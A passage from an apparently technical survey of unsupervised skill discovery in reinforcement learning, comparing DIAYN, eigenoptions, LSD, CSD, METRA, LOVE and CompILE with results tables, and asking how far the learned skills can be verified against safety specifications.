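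In continuous worlds, skills are also rewarded for moving apart, because a neural network can't easily distinguish positions that are almost the same. In an empty square with six codes, the skills moved away from one another in different directions. The reward for separating further soon levels off, though. As the table shows, raising the discriminator's confidence from 0.99 to 1 adds only 0.01 nats.

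Adding more codes would not make static skills useful. Without the bonus for randomness, and ignoring the time skills take to reach their cells, the mutual information in FourRooms can't exceed $\log 104\approx4.64$, the entropy of a uniform distribution over the cells. It reaches that value only if each skill stays in a single cell and the skills together occupy all 104. If each skill could reach its cell from anywhere, every end set would be known exactly, but the model would have $104\times104=10,816$ state-skill pairs, compared with 416 state-action pairs in the flat model.

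Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) suspect in *URLB* that something similar happens with simulated robots. They argue that if a robot has few skill codes and its episodes have a fixed length, the easiest skills to recognise are different ways of lying on the ground. This is a hypothesis to explain poor scores, and they did not count how many skills were like this.

Their argument also affects how to interpret the 2018 hopper results. In the software used there, an episode ends when the hopper falls. The reward averages above zero once the discriminator does better than chance, so longer episodes collect more of it. Eysenbach and colleagues say they keep the $-\log p(z)$ term partly to encourage the agent to stay alive. This setup rewards the hopper for keeping its balance, which is much of the task. It doesn't explain why the half cheetah also learned to run, since a fall does not end the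 episode in the standard half-cheetah task. Later methods, including LSD, CSD and METRA, address static skills by building a measure of distance into the objective.

### Codes without meaning

Nothing in the objective ties a particular code to a particular behaviour. Let $\sigma$ be any reordering of the four codes. Give code $\sigma(z)$ the behaviour that code $z$ had, and reorder the discriminator's outputs in the same way, so that

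$$q'(\sigma(z)\mid s)=q(z\mid s).$$

Every code has the same prior probability of 1/4, so reassigning the codes among the skills leaves every reward the same. All $4!=24$ orderings score equally well, and which one an agent learns depends on its random starting weights and on randomness during training. Someone therefore has to run the agent with code 3 to find out what that code does.

If retraining only relabelled the skills, it would be a minor nuisance, because a verifier could run each skill after training, establish a contract for it and attach the contract to the skill's code. But a retrained agent may also have different behaviours, which is a harder problem. In FourRooms, four static skills could stand in any of 4,598,126 sets of four cells. Once the skills have arrived, the agent earns $\log 4$ per step with any of these sets, whichever of the set's 24 labellings it uses. Short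 episodes favour cells close to the start, but many sets still tie.

The 2018 paper contains a tie of this kind for two skills on a square grid. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, without a bonus for randomness, dividing the grid into top and bottom halves is optimal, and they note that left and right halves work equally well. Suppose the specification forbids the left half. The left-right division then gives one skill an entirely forbidden region and the other an entirely safe one, but the top-bottom division makes both regions half forbidden, so neither can serve as an abstract state. Retraining could replace the left-right division with the top-bottom one without changing the training score.

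Eysenbach and colleagues claim that changing the random seed has no noticeable effect on the skills. Their evidence includes the spread of task rewards over five seeds on the pendulum and mountain car, and average performance on later tasks. Those measures can stay the same while the individual skills change. Their imitation experiment relies on such changes, because they needed demonstrations that none of the agent's own skills had produced and got them by training the method again with a different seed.

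In that experiment, the discriminator picked the skill most likely to have visited the demonstrated states. Across 600 demonstrations, higher discriminator scores correlated with closer matches, and Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that in a safety-critical setting a user could avoid tasks with low scores. This would be a sensible filter, but it can't replace a contract, because the score covers only the states in the demonstration and the chosen skill may pass through others. On the half cheetah, the method imitated three of four demonstrations and failed on a handstand.

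### Why training stays close to home

Even when the best-scoring skills would spread out, the discriminator can discourage the agent from finding them. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the discriminator's lack of training data for new states, which makes its predictions there likely to be uncertain or wrong. An agent with four skills that earns 1.39 nats in a familiar cell may earn 0 in a new one, or $-0.92$ if the discriminator gives the skill being run a probability of only 0.10. The agent then loses reward by exploring the new cell, even if no other skill ever goes there.

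Strouse and colleagues' remedy, DISDAIN, trains several discriminators and adds a bonus where they disagree:

$$r_{\text{bonus}}=H\Big[\tfrac1N\sum_i q_{\phi_i}(Z\mid s)\Big]-\tfrac1N\sum_i H\big[q_{\phi_i}(Z\mid s)\big].$$

Suppose that in a new cell one of two discriminators assigns probability 1 to code 1 and the other assigns probability 1 to code 2. Their average is split evenly between the two codes, so its entropy is 0.69. Each discriminator's own entropy is 0, so the bonus is 0.69. If code 1 is running, the ordinary reward from the averaged prediction is also 0.69. With a bonus weight of 1, the total is 1.39 and the agent loses nothing by exploring. If both discriminators assign the two codes equal probability, the two entropy terms cancel and there is no bonus. This is the right result when two skills really do share a cell, because more data would not separate them.

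Strouse and colleagues tested this in a 104-cell FourRooms with a stand-still action. Each episode started in the top left corner and lasted 20 steps, long enough to reach all but one cell, and the agent had 128 codes. They estimated the effective number of skills by exponentiating the average reward. Agents without the bonus never exceeded 30 skills and barely left the first room, while agents with it explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, around 90 in the best runs. A simple bonus for rarely visited cells worked about as well here. In 57 Atari games, where counting visits is impractical, DISDAIN also increased the number of skills, while a standard exploration bonus hardly helped.

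These agents used a variant of DIAYN in which the discriminator received only the last state of each 20-step run and the actions earned no bonus for randomness. Using only the last state happens to suit verification, because it makes each skill's end point distinctive. Strouse and colleagues also checked the end points directly by choosing a goal cell, running the skill that the discriminator associated with it and recording whether the agent arrived. Agents with more skills reached more of the goals. But every run began in the same corner, so the test doesn't show where a skill ends when it starts elsewhere, and it doesn't record the cells crossed on the way.

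*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) points out a limit of this remedy. Once a few skills have visited a new region and the discriminators agree about it, the remaining skills get no bonus for going there. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) uses the DISDAIN bonus to address a problem at the very beginning of training, when all codes still produce similar movements. The discriminator can't learn to separate them, so the skills receive no useful reward for becoming different.

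### Skills as a starting point

One reply to these criticisms is that Eysenbach and colleagues proposed DIAYN's skills as pre-training, not as a description of the world. An agent first practises without reward, then someone picks the best skill for a task and continues to train it on the task reward. For that purpose it doesn't matter what code 3 means or whether another run would produce the same skills. On the half cheetah, hopper and ant, agents that started from a DIAYN skill learned faster than agents that started from random weights, although the comparison did not count the pre-training.

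*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) gives the reply some theoretical support. It represents each policy by the share of time the policy spends in each state. The achievable distributions form a polytope, a many-sided solid, and for any reward that depends only on the state, at least one optimal policy lies at a corner. The paper shows that maximising mutual information also selects corners, so every skill is optimal for some reward. This is a weak guarantee, because a skill that stands in the unsafe cell is optimal for a reward for standing there.

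The skills cover very few of the corners. Under a regularity condition, the method learns at most as many distinct skills as there are states, and any extra codes become duplicates, while there can be up to $|A|^{|S|}$ corners. FourRooms, with 104 states and four actions, therefore has at most 104 distinct skills but up to $4^{104}$, or about $4\times10^{62}$, corners. In one three-state example, the method learns only two skills. An upper-level policy that can only choose among the learned skills will therefore miss the best behaviour for many tasks.

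The positive result is that the average of the skills' state distributions is the best starting point when an adversary picks the reward after pre-training. It gives the lowest worst-case penalty, which counts both the reward the agent fails to collect and how far it has to move from its starting distribution. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine call the assumed method of adaptation idealised, because it adjusts the time spent in each state directly, whereas a real agent can only do so indirectly, by changing its network's weights. They also let every skill have its own parameters, while DIAYN's skills share one network.

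The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark tests the reply. Laskin and colleagues ran eight pre-training methods on a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a Jaco robot arm, with four tasks each. Agents practised without reward for up to two million steps and then had 100,000 steps to learn a task. The table gives average scores over the four tasks, each with ten random seeds. For these scores, agents that saw coordinates had 100,000 steps of pre-training, and those that saw images had a million.

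| Robot and input | No pre-training | DIAYN | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, coordinates | 628 | 495 | 711 (Disagreement) |
| Four-legged robot, coordinates | 254 | 247 | 584 (APS) |
| Jaco arm, coordinates | 100 | 48 | 165 (APS) |
| Walker, images | 119 | 140 | 365 (Disagreement) |
| Four-legged robot, images | 224 | 254 | 375 (RND) |
| Jaco arm, images | 31 | 14 | 79 (ICM) |

With coordinates, DIAYN pre-training gave a lower score than no pre-training in 10 of the 12 tasks. With images, it raised the walking robots' scores slightly and lowered the arm's. Disagreement, RND and ICM learn no skills and reward the agent for reaching states where its own models' predictions are poor or differ. Laskin and colleagues conclude that methods that learn skills perform worse than the rest. APS, which learns skills but also rewards the agent for visiting varied states, is an exception in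 the table.

The comparison may underrate skill-based methods, because the benchmark fine-tunes every method in the same way, and Laskin and colleagues suggest that methods with skill codes need a better procedure. None of the eight methods they tested solved the benchmark. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) later reported near-optimal scores from images with an agent that learns a model of the world. It also warned that pre-training and testing take place in almost the same environment, which makes the benchmark easier for such agents.

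This reply does not solve the verification problem, because fine-tuning changes the skill's policy, and a contract established before fine-tuning no longer applies. Pre-training may make a task faster to learn, but the proof has to start from the finished agent.

Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, tried using skills for another purpose, to supply examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. Their agent steers a point around a block to a goal. Before exploring, it learns a "safe set" of states from recorded runs, some of which reach the goal while others deliberately break the constraint. In an image-based version where hand-designed controllers produced the runs, the basic method needed at least 125 demonstrations, and a modified one worked with 25. The researchers then asked whether unsupervised skills could replace the controllers. Skill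 codes are convenient here because someone can sort them into goal-reaching and constraint-breaking ones, then generate more runs of either kind.

Plain DIAYN gives an agent no particular reason to head for the goal, because its objective doesn't favour one distinctive place over another. For their unsupervised data, Quessy and colleagues used State-Marginal Matching, a related method that adds a target distribution $p^*(s)$ over states to the reward. They report that this term made goal-reaching behaviour much more efficient to learn. As with the ant's centre of mass, the useful skills came from telling the agent which states matter. The sorting also needed human input, a constraint function that marks each state as a violation or not. A labelling function gives a verifier the same information.

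## Skills built on distance: eigenoptions, LSD, CSD and METRA

In DIAYN, a skill that takes one step to the left and then stands still can earn the full reward. Eigenoptions, LSD, CSD and METRA reward movement instead, so a skill earns more the farther it travels in its own direction. They differ in how they measure distance. Eigenoptions, the oldest of the four, also have a rule for where each behaviour stops, which matters more for verification than how far a skill travels.

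### Eigenoptions

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the world as a graph. Each state is a node, and two nodes are joined if the agent can move between them in one step. The matrix $A$ has a 1 for each joined pair, and the diagonal matrix $D$ counts each node's neighbours. The graph Laplacian is $L=D-A$. Each of its eigenvectors, the vectors $e$ for which $Le=\lambda e$, gives every state a number, and when $\lambda$ is small these numbers change slowly from one state to the next. (The experiments use a rescaled version of $L$.)

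Each eigenvector defines a reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$r(s,s')=e(s')-e(s).$$

The agent also gets an extra action, "terminate", which is worth zero. It learns the best policy for this reward. The option stops in any state where no other action is worth more than zero, and it can start in any other state. Without discounting, the total reward is $e(\text{end})-e(\text{start})$, so walking in circles earns nothing. An option can't stand still in a state from which it could gain more reward, which rules out static skills.

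The table uses a corridor of four cells as an example. It starts with the eigenvector that has the second-smallest eigenvalue, because the one with the smallest is constant and gives no reward. Reversing an eigenvector's signs gives another option.

| Eigenvector | Values in cells 1 to 4 | Option ends in | With signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | −0.65, −0.27, 0.27, 0.65 | cell 4 | cell 1 |
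| Third | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | cell 1 or 4, whichever is nearer | cell 2 or 3, whichever is nearer |

The discount factor can change these end points. The fourth eigenvector has the values 0.27, −0.65, 0.65 and −0.27. To get from cell 1 to the peak in cell 3, the agent first loses 0.92 and then gains 1.31. With $\gamma=0.9$ the discounted gain outweighs the loss, but with $\gamma=0.5$ it doesn't, so the option stops in cell 1.

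Machado and colleagues prove that every eigenoption has at least one end state if the number of states is finite and $\gamma<1$. A verifier can list these end states before the agent runs. Slips don't add to the list, because the option continues when the agent slips into another cell. The hand-written doorway options, in contrast, end as soon as the agent leaves the room. The theorem doesn't show that an eigenoption reaches an end state from every start, so an option contract would still need the probability that it does.

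The environment doesn't always uniquely determine an option's end states, though. In one test environment, an open 10-by-10 room, the slowest horizontal and vertical eigenvectors of $L$ have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of them is also an eigenvector. The horizontal eigenvector gives an option that ends in any of the ten cells along one wall, while an equal mixture gives an option that ends in a single corner. Two numerical software packages could therefore return different options for the same room.

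In a four-room grid, the first eigenoptions lead to individual rooms, and the fifth is the first to stop at a doorway. Machado and colleagues intended this because they wanted options that help an agent explore. They computed the average number of steps a random walk needs to get from one random state to another. Adding doorway options to the primitive actions increased this average, because the agent kept moving between rooms and seldom reached the corners. The first few eigenoptions also increased it, but a larger set greatly reduced it. A few doorway options suit an abstract model but can be a poor choice for exploration.

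Eigenoptions also helped agents learn to reach a goal in the opposite corner, and 64 options worked best. These agents picked options and primitive actions at random while gathering experience, but the policy they learned used only primitive actions, so the finished agent had no hierarchy to verify.

For larger worlds, Machado and colleagues replaced the graph with a table of observed changes from one state to the next. In the Atari games, each state was the console's 1,024 bits of memory, and 25,000 recorded transitions gave 1,024 options. The researchers looked through all the options. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, some options took the chicken to a particular lane, and one scored 28 points without using the game's reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, some headed for staircases, ropes and doors. People supplied these descriptions afterwards for selected options, and the researchers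 call the evidence anecdotal. Abel notes that later work extended eigenoptions to worlds with random transitions.

### LSD: straight-line distance

Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD) learns the map that eigenoptions take as given. A neural network $\phi$ turns each state into a point in a "latent" space, and a skill code $z$ is a direction in that space. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-Constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, began with a standard lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the first and last states of a run, $s_0$ and $s_T$. Up to a constant, it equals

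$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^\top z\big]-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\rVert^2\big].$$

The first term rewards movement in the direction $z$, and the second penalises long movements. Both measure movement only in the latent space. A network can turn a slight bend of a robot's knee into a latent movement of any length, so the robot can maximise this objective by holding different poses.

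LSD drops the second term and ties the latent space to the real one:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^\top z\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert\le\lVert x-y\rVert\ \text{ for all states } x,y.$$

The condition is a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how fast a function can change. If $z$ has length 1, a skill's total reward can't exceed the straight-line distance between its first and last states. A skill that ends 0.1 units from its start can earn at most 0.1, while one that ends 50 units away can earn 50. The reward for a single step is $(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z$, which has the same form as the eigenoption reward, but LSD has no "terminate" action.

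Rewarding distance allows a new kind of degeneracy, in which skills that all do the same thing still earn reward. Suppose four skills, with the usual codes $(1,0,0,0)$ and so on, all run to the same spot 50 units away. If $\phi$ maps that movement to 50 units along the first axis, the first skill earns 50 and the others nothing, an average of 12.5. Park, Choi and colleagues therefore shift the codes so that they sum to zero. The first becomes $(1,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$, and any movement that all the skills share earns zero on average.

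Half cheetah and ant robots trained with DIAYN or a similar method called DADS finished closer to their starting states than robots acting at random. The ant trained with LSD ran far from the start in almost every direction. With 16 separate codes, it learned five ways of moving around, six of rotating, three poses and two flips.

LSD can also steer towards a goal $g$ without further training, by choosing the code that points from $\phi(s)$ to $\phi(g)$. Park, Choi and colleagues tested this in an empty plane, where a point moves up to one unit along each axis per step. Training episodes lasted 10 steps, and in the test the point had 100 steps to reach a random goal. The table gives the share of goals reached, averaged over eight runs. DIAYN-XYO is a variant of DIAYN in which the discriminator receives only the position and the policy receives everything except the position.

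| Goals drawn from | LSD | DIAYN | DIAYN-XYO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| ±20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| ±40 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| ±80 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

LSD reached goals far outside the area it had trained in. The test suits LSD because it takes place in an empty plane, where straight-line distance is exactly the right measure. LSD also chooses a new code at every step, so each skill, treated as an option, lasts one step. The high scores therefore come from a hierarchy that is degenerate by definition.

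### CSD: distance in terms of difficulty

Straight-line distance treats every variable alike. A robot arm beside a movable object can travel far by waving its gripper, and LSD's arm did this and ignored the object unless the experimenters restricted its reward to the object's position. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, changed the measure. Their method, CSD, learns to predict the next state as a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma(s)$. The latent distance between $s$ and $s'$ may then be at most

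$$d(s,s')=(s'-\mu(s))^\top\,\Sigma(s)^{-1}\,(s'-\mu(s)).$$

This number is large for transitions that the current skills rarely produce. Suppose the gripper's position usually varies by 1 cm around the prediction and the object's by 0.1 cm. A 1 cm deviation then counts as $1^2=1$ for the gripper and $10^2=100$ for the object. Once the robot has learned to push the object around, the object's position varies more, so the same deviation counts for less. CSD therefore discourages easy skills as well as static ones.

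Park, Lee and colleagues ran 50 random skills in a simulated kitchen and counted how many of 13 tasks, such as opening a microwave, were completed in at least one run. With 16 codes, CSD completed 10 on average, DIAYN 4, LSD 2 and DADS none. In three tests with a robot arm, only CSD learned to move the object without the researchers specifying that the object mattered.

The kitchen result measures coverage, not the reliability that a contract requires. If a random run has only a 5 per cent chance of opening the microwave, the chance that at least one of 50 runs opens it is $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92 per cent, so the task would usually count as learned.

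CSD also does badly on stability under retraining, because its measure of distance keeps changing. During training, the reward first favoured the sliding cabinet, then the kettle, then the microwave. The preference for rare transitions is another risk. If a robot seldom knocks things over, CSD assigns a large distance to doing so, and its objective doesn't account for whether a difficult behaviour is useful or harmful. Park, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also miss slow-moving skills.

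### METRA: distance in steps

METRA measures distance by the number of steps between two states. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, keep LSD's reward but replace its constraint with

$$\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(s')\rVert\le 1\quad\text{for all states } s,s' \text{ one step apart}.$$

Any route of $n$ steps can then cover at most $n$ units in the latent space. In FourRooms, two cells on opposite sides of a wall, each three cells along the wall from the doorway, are 2 units apart in a straight line, but the agent needs 8 steps to get from one to the other. LSD can place them at most 2 units apart in its latent space, whereas METRA can place them up to 8 apart because its measure takes account of walls. METRA's measure also works for camera images, where the straight-line distance between two sets of pixel values may mean little.

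For a code of length 1, a skill that takes one step and then stands still can earn a total reward of at most 1, however long the episode, while a skill that walks to a cell 12 steps away can earn up to 12.

Park, Rybkin and Levine compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots, with eight training runs each. They measured coverage by running 48 random skills and counting the one-unit squares the robot visited or, in a kitchen environment, the tasks it completed. METRA had the best coverage in most environments. It was the only method that learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around from images alone. The floor in those images had a colour gradient that showed the robot's position, which helps any method that rewards going to new places. On five later tasks, an upper-level policy using METRA's skills did best or nearly best. That policy chose a new skill every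 25 or 50 steps, although each skill had lasted a whole episode of 200 or 400 steps during training.

METRA's latent distance between two states is the same in both directions, but the number of steps often isn't. A robot may need one step to fall off a ledge and 50 to climb back, and METRA can place the two states at most 1 apart. States that are easy to enter and hard to leave are a typical concern of safety specifications, and METRA's map puts them close to the states around them.

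### Is distance really the reason?

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, dispute this explanation of METRA's success. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning, the family that includes DIAYN.) METRA's training uses one penalty weight for all transitions, so it limits only their average squared step length. Constraining each transition would require a separate weight for each. The researchers trained METRA on the ant for 20 million steps and measured 10,000 transitions. The average was 0.9884, just under the limit of 1, but individual values varied widely, and some exceeded the limit.

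They also show that METRA's rule for training $\phi$ approximates a standard lower bound on mutual information. The first part of the bound rewards a latent step for pointing along its own code, and the second penalises it for also matching randomly drawn codes. METRA trains the policy with only the first part. For codes spread evenly around the unit circle, and a latent step of length $r$ pointing exactly along its code, the two rewards are as follows.

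| Length of latent step | First part only (METRA) | Both parts (mutual information) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.06 |

With both parts, a step ten times as long receives less than three times the reward, so Zheng and colleagues call the second part an anti-exploration term. They built a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), which trains $\phi$ on the mutual-information bound and the policy on the first part alone. On six tasks, CSF performed about as well as METRA, although METRA was slightly better at reaching goals with the humanoid. When they put the second part back into the policy's reward, CSF failed to discover skills.

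CSF shows that learning good skills doesn't require METRA's distance. But plain mutual information, which is DIAYN's objective, still failed. CSF isn't robust either, since it collapsed when Zheng and colleagues compared steps and codes by anything other than the inner product $(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z$. Researchers have so far tested both methods mostly on simulated robots with continuous actions, and Zheng and colleagues say it is unclear how well CSF would handle randomness, hidden information or discrete actions.

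For a verifier, the broken constraint matters more than the dispute about mutual information. If every step moved the agent at most one latent unit, $\phi$ would give a simple safety guarantee. If the unsafe region were at least 30 latent units from the robot, no 25-step skill could enter it, and the contract's condition on the states along the way would hold automatically. But an average squared length of 1 allows half the steps to have a squared length of 0.2 and half 1.8. The longer steps cover 1.34 units each, so the robot could cross 30 units in 23 steps. To recover the guarantee, a verifier would have to find the longest latent step over all possible transitions and divide latent distances by it. Sampling 10,000 transitions can't establish that maximum.

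### Coverage and meaning

On the ant and the humanoid, METRA's two latent dimensions tracked the robot's position on the floor, because position takes the most steps to change. LSD's did much the same. Park, Choi and colleagues computed correlations between the latent dimensions and the ant's state variables, and found almost none for the leg joints. Such correlations are better evidence of meaning than a description written after watching a video, because anyone can repeat the calculation.

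As in DIAYN, the codes have no fixed meaning. Rotating $\phi$ and the codes by the same angle leaves every reward unchanged, so one training run may use the code $(1,0)$ for north and another may use it for south-west. Park, Rybkin and Levine found varied movement in all eight of their runs, so the general type of behaviour is more consistent across runs than the direction assigned to each code. An engineer could measure the rotation after each run and correct for it.

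A harder problem arises when one latent dimension mixes several variables. Suppose a robot has position $x$, a door is open by an amount $h$, and $\phi=0.6x+0.8h$, which satisfies LSD's constraint. Moving the robot 5 units changes $\phi$ by 3, and so does moving the robot 1 unit and the door 3. Someone who knows only that a skill changes $\phi$ by 3 can't tell whether the door is open, and if the specification mentions the door, no region of this latent space has a consistent label. Adding dimensions doesn't necessarily help. When Park, Choi and colleagues gave the ant three to five dimensions, it still learned mainly to move around, and some codes became duplicates of the same direction.

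The most direct remedy is for a person to choose the variables, as in the robot-arm experiments that used only the object's position, but the agent then ignores everything the person left out. CSD without this help did about as well as the best earlier method with it, and improved further when given the same help. Klissarov and colleagues describe another approach, a family of methods that use large language models, for instance to give feedback or to express a reward as code. A behaviour trained this way has a description from the start, but the description states what someone wanted the behaviour to be. The contract must still specify whether a skill trained to "open the cabinet" opens it, and what it knocks over on the way.

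### Giving directional skills an end

Like DIAYN's skills, those of LSD, CSD and METRA run for a fixed time and have no end sets. Their codes are often continuous, so the upper level has infinitely many choices unless someone restricts it to a finite set, such as eight compass directions.

Even with eight directions, the contracts are hard to chain because the end sets grow with each call. An eigenoption gathers many starting states into a few end states, but a directional skill shifts its starting region and adds error. Suppose a robot starts in a region 1 unit wide, and each call moves it 25 units, within 5 degrees of the intended direction. The region is about 5.4 units wide after one call and about 45 units wide after ten calls in the same direction.

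An engineer could use the goal-steering procedure of LSD and METRA to define options that can start in any state and still have one small end set each. Each option would recompute the code at every step to point at a goal $g$, and stop within 3 units of it, the radius that counted as success in the ant tasks. The upper level would then choose only among goals. The engineer could also place the goals so that no end set crosses a boundary in the specification, which would provide the agreement with the labelling function that a learned latent space lacks.

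This construction fixes only the robot's position on arrival. The robot may arrive at speed or upside down, and the next option has to work from that state. The arrival rate must also be high from every starting state. LSD reached the farthest goals 92 per cent of the time on average in an empty plane, a rate that would give only a 43 per cent chance of ten arrivals in a row. The route is also unconstrained, so the option may take the robot straight through the unsafe region if it lies between the robot and $g$.

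## Skills cut from recorded behaviour, checked against known subtasks

DIAYN and METRA skills have no correct end points to check against, so claims that they make sense rest on maps, videos and descriptions that people supply afterwards. Skills cut from recorded behaviour can be tested more strictly if a program made the recordings by carrying out known subtasks in order ("pick up the heart, then the tree"). Researchers can hide the list of subtasks from the learning method, let it cut the recordings into skills, and count how many cuts fall where one subtask ended and the next began.

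### One recording, many ways to cut it

Most methods treat the cuts as hidden variables. A recording consists of states $s_1,\dots,s_T$ and actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$. The model divides it into $M$ segments, gives segment $i$ a code $z_i$, and predicts the actions with a single policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$. The likelihood of the recorded actions is then

$$p(a_{1:T}\mid s_{1:T})=\sum_{b,z}p(b,z)\prod_{i=1}^{M}\ \prod_{t\,\in\,\text{segment } i}\pi(a_t\mid s_t,z_i),$$

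where $b$ stands for the boundaries and the prior $p(b,z)$ says how plausible each set of boundaries and codes is before anyone looks at the actions. The sum has too many terms to compute, so a second network reads the recording and guesses the boundaries and codes, and training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood.

Suppose an agent fetches two of four objects. Each trip takes four moves and a pick-up, so the recording has ten steps. The natural cut makes two segments, one for each object. A model could also leave the recording whole and give each ordered pair of objects its own code. The input to the policy for "tree, then diamond" shows whether the tree is still there, so the policy can predict all ten actions. Or the model could make ten segments, with one code for each of the four directions of movement and one for picking up. Given its own boundaries and codes, each version predicts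 every recorded action with probability 1, so only the prior, which the designer chooses, can favour one over another.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) call this problem underspecification in *Learning Options via Compression*. The two unhelpful cuts match the one-step options and the single dominant option that reward training produces, although no reward is used here.

### Charging for the description

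Their method, LOVE, adds a cost for describing each recording as a list of skills. If the listener already knows what every skill does, the sender only has to name the skill at the start of each segment. With the best possible code, the average message has length

$$L=n_s\,H(z),$$

where $n_s$ is the average number of segments per recording and $H(z)$ is the entropy of the codes in use. LOVE minimises $L$ while keeping the prediction error below a set limit. The table applies this cost to the ten-step example, assuming that all pairs of objects and all five actions are equally common.

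| Segments | Codes needed | Entropy per code (nats) | Message length (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.61 | 16.09 |

The penalty on message length rules out one-step skills but not one skill per recording. One skill per recording gives the shortest message, because the agent never fetches the same object twice and a single code for the whole recording doesn't have to allow for repeats. A full description length would also include the bits needed to describe the skills themselves, and twelve long skills need more bits than four short ones. Jiang and colleagues leave this part out of their objective and rely on the tendency of neural networks to find simple solutions.

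The limit of ten codes probably prevents the one-segment solution in their experiments. Their recordings show an agent collecting three of six objects, which it can do in $6\times5\times4=120$ orders, too many for each to have its own code. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) also combines a description-length term with a maximum number of skills.

Training can still get stuck on one-step skills, even though they score badly. Jiang and colleagues therefore require every skill to last at least three steps during training, and they drop this rule afterwards.

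### How well the boundaries match

The simplest test of LOVE has no actions. Each sequence contains six blocks of three frames, and each block is yellow, blue or green. The test compared LOVE with VTA, a method that uses the same model but maximises only likelihood. Both reached nearly the same likelihood bound, yet they cut the sequences differently. On average over five runs, 99 per cent of LOVE's boundaries were correct, compared with 87 per cent of VTA's. LOVE found 85 per cent of the true boundaries, while VTA found 79 per cent. VTA's results also varied much more between runs. This is direct evidence that likelihood doesn't determine the skills, even in data this simple.

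The more demanding test used 2,000 recordings of shortest paths in a 10-by-10 grid with walls. The next table gives precision (the share of a method's boundaries that are correct), recall (the share of true boundaries it finds) and F1, which combines the two. DDO is another likelihood-based method.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDO | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| DDO, minimum length of three steps | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
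| VTA | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| VTA, minimum length of three steps | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| LOVE | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Without a minimum length, DDO and VTA cut at almost every step. They therefore find every true boundary, but only about one cut in five is right, since the agent needs about five steps per object. With a minimum length, they no longer cut at almost every step, but they still make about twice as many cuts as there are true boundaries and miss nearly half of the true ones.

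Performance on new tasks is a poor substitute for these scores. Jiang and colleagues gave the skills to agents that had to collect objects in a specified order. With three objects, DDO's skills with the minimum length helped about as much as LOVE's. They stopped at seemingly random places, but they tended to head towards objects, which was enough to help exploration. With five objects and a reward only for completing the whole list, LOVE was the only method that earned any reward.

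LOVE's scores are encouraging for a verifier but not sufficient. Ignoring walls, the grid has 100 cells, and each of the six objects is either present or gone, so there are $100\times2^6=6,400$ states. If every skill ended exactly when the agent picked up an object, there would be only $6\times2^5=192$ end states. But one boundary in ten is false, and unless those errors fall in a few predictable places, the number of end states can grow back towards 6,400. The agents that used LOVE's skills also kept their primitive actions, so they could make a new decision in any cell, regardless of where the skills ended.

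### Telling the model how many segments to find

*CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2018), an earlier method, builds in more assumptions about the segments. The designer supplies the number of segments, $M$, and a prior favours segments about three steps long. Kipf and colleagues chose this prior to prevent both one-step segments and a single segment covering the whole recording. The network finds the end of the first segment, assigns that segment a code, masks out that part of the recording, and repeats the process on the rest.

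In a grid world much like the one LOVE later used, CompILE reliably found the boundaries between pick-up tasks, even when it was trained on recordings with three tasks and tested on recordings with five, as long as the experimenters gave it the new number of tasks. The harder test used a simulated two-jointed arm, which a hand-written controller moved to touch three coloured targets in order. The table gives averages over five runs. The "surprisal" baseline cuts wherever another network assigned the lowest probability to the recorded action.

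| Method and information supplied | Boundaries exactly right | F1 | F1, allowing an error of one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 24.8% | 39.0% | 47.1% |
| CompILE, three segments (correct) | 62.0% | 74.3% | 78.9% |
| CompILE, four segments | 53.4% | 66.6% | 75.3% |
| CompILE, five segments | 29.8% | 47.3% | 65.6% |
| CompILE, three segments and each segment's target | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

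With two extra segments, accuracy falls by more than half, although Kipf and colleagues say that it degrades slightly when the model has too many segments. The first column exaggerates the damage, because it compares boundaries in order and one extra boundary can misalign all the later ones. F1, which ignores the order, still drops by 27 percentage points. Someone who has to guess the number of subtasks can't rely on the scores in the second row.

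The last row is more useful to a safety engineer. The experimenters trained this version with labels for each segment's target, but not for where the segments ended. It learned to find almost every boundary, and it needed no labels on new recordings. The labels also give each code a name that a person chose in advance, but someone who can supply them has already designed much of the hierarchy.

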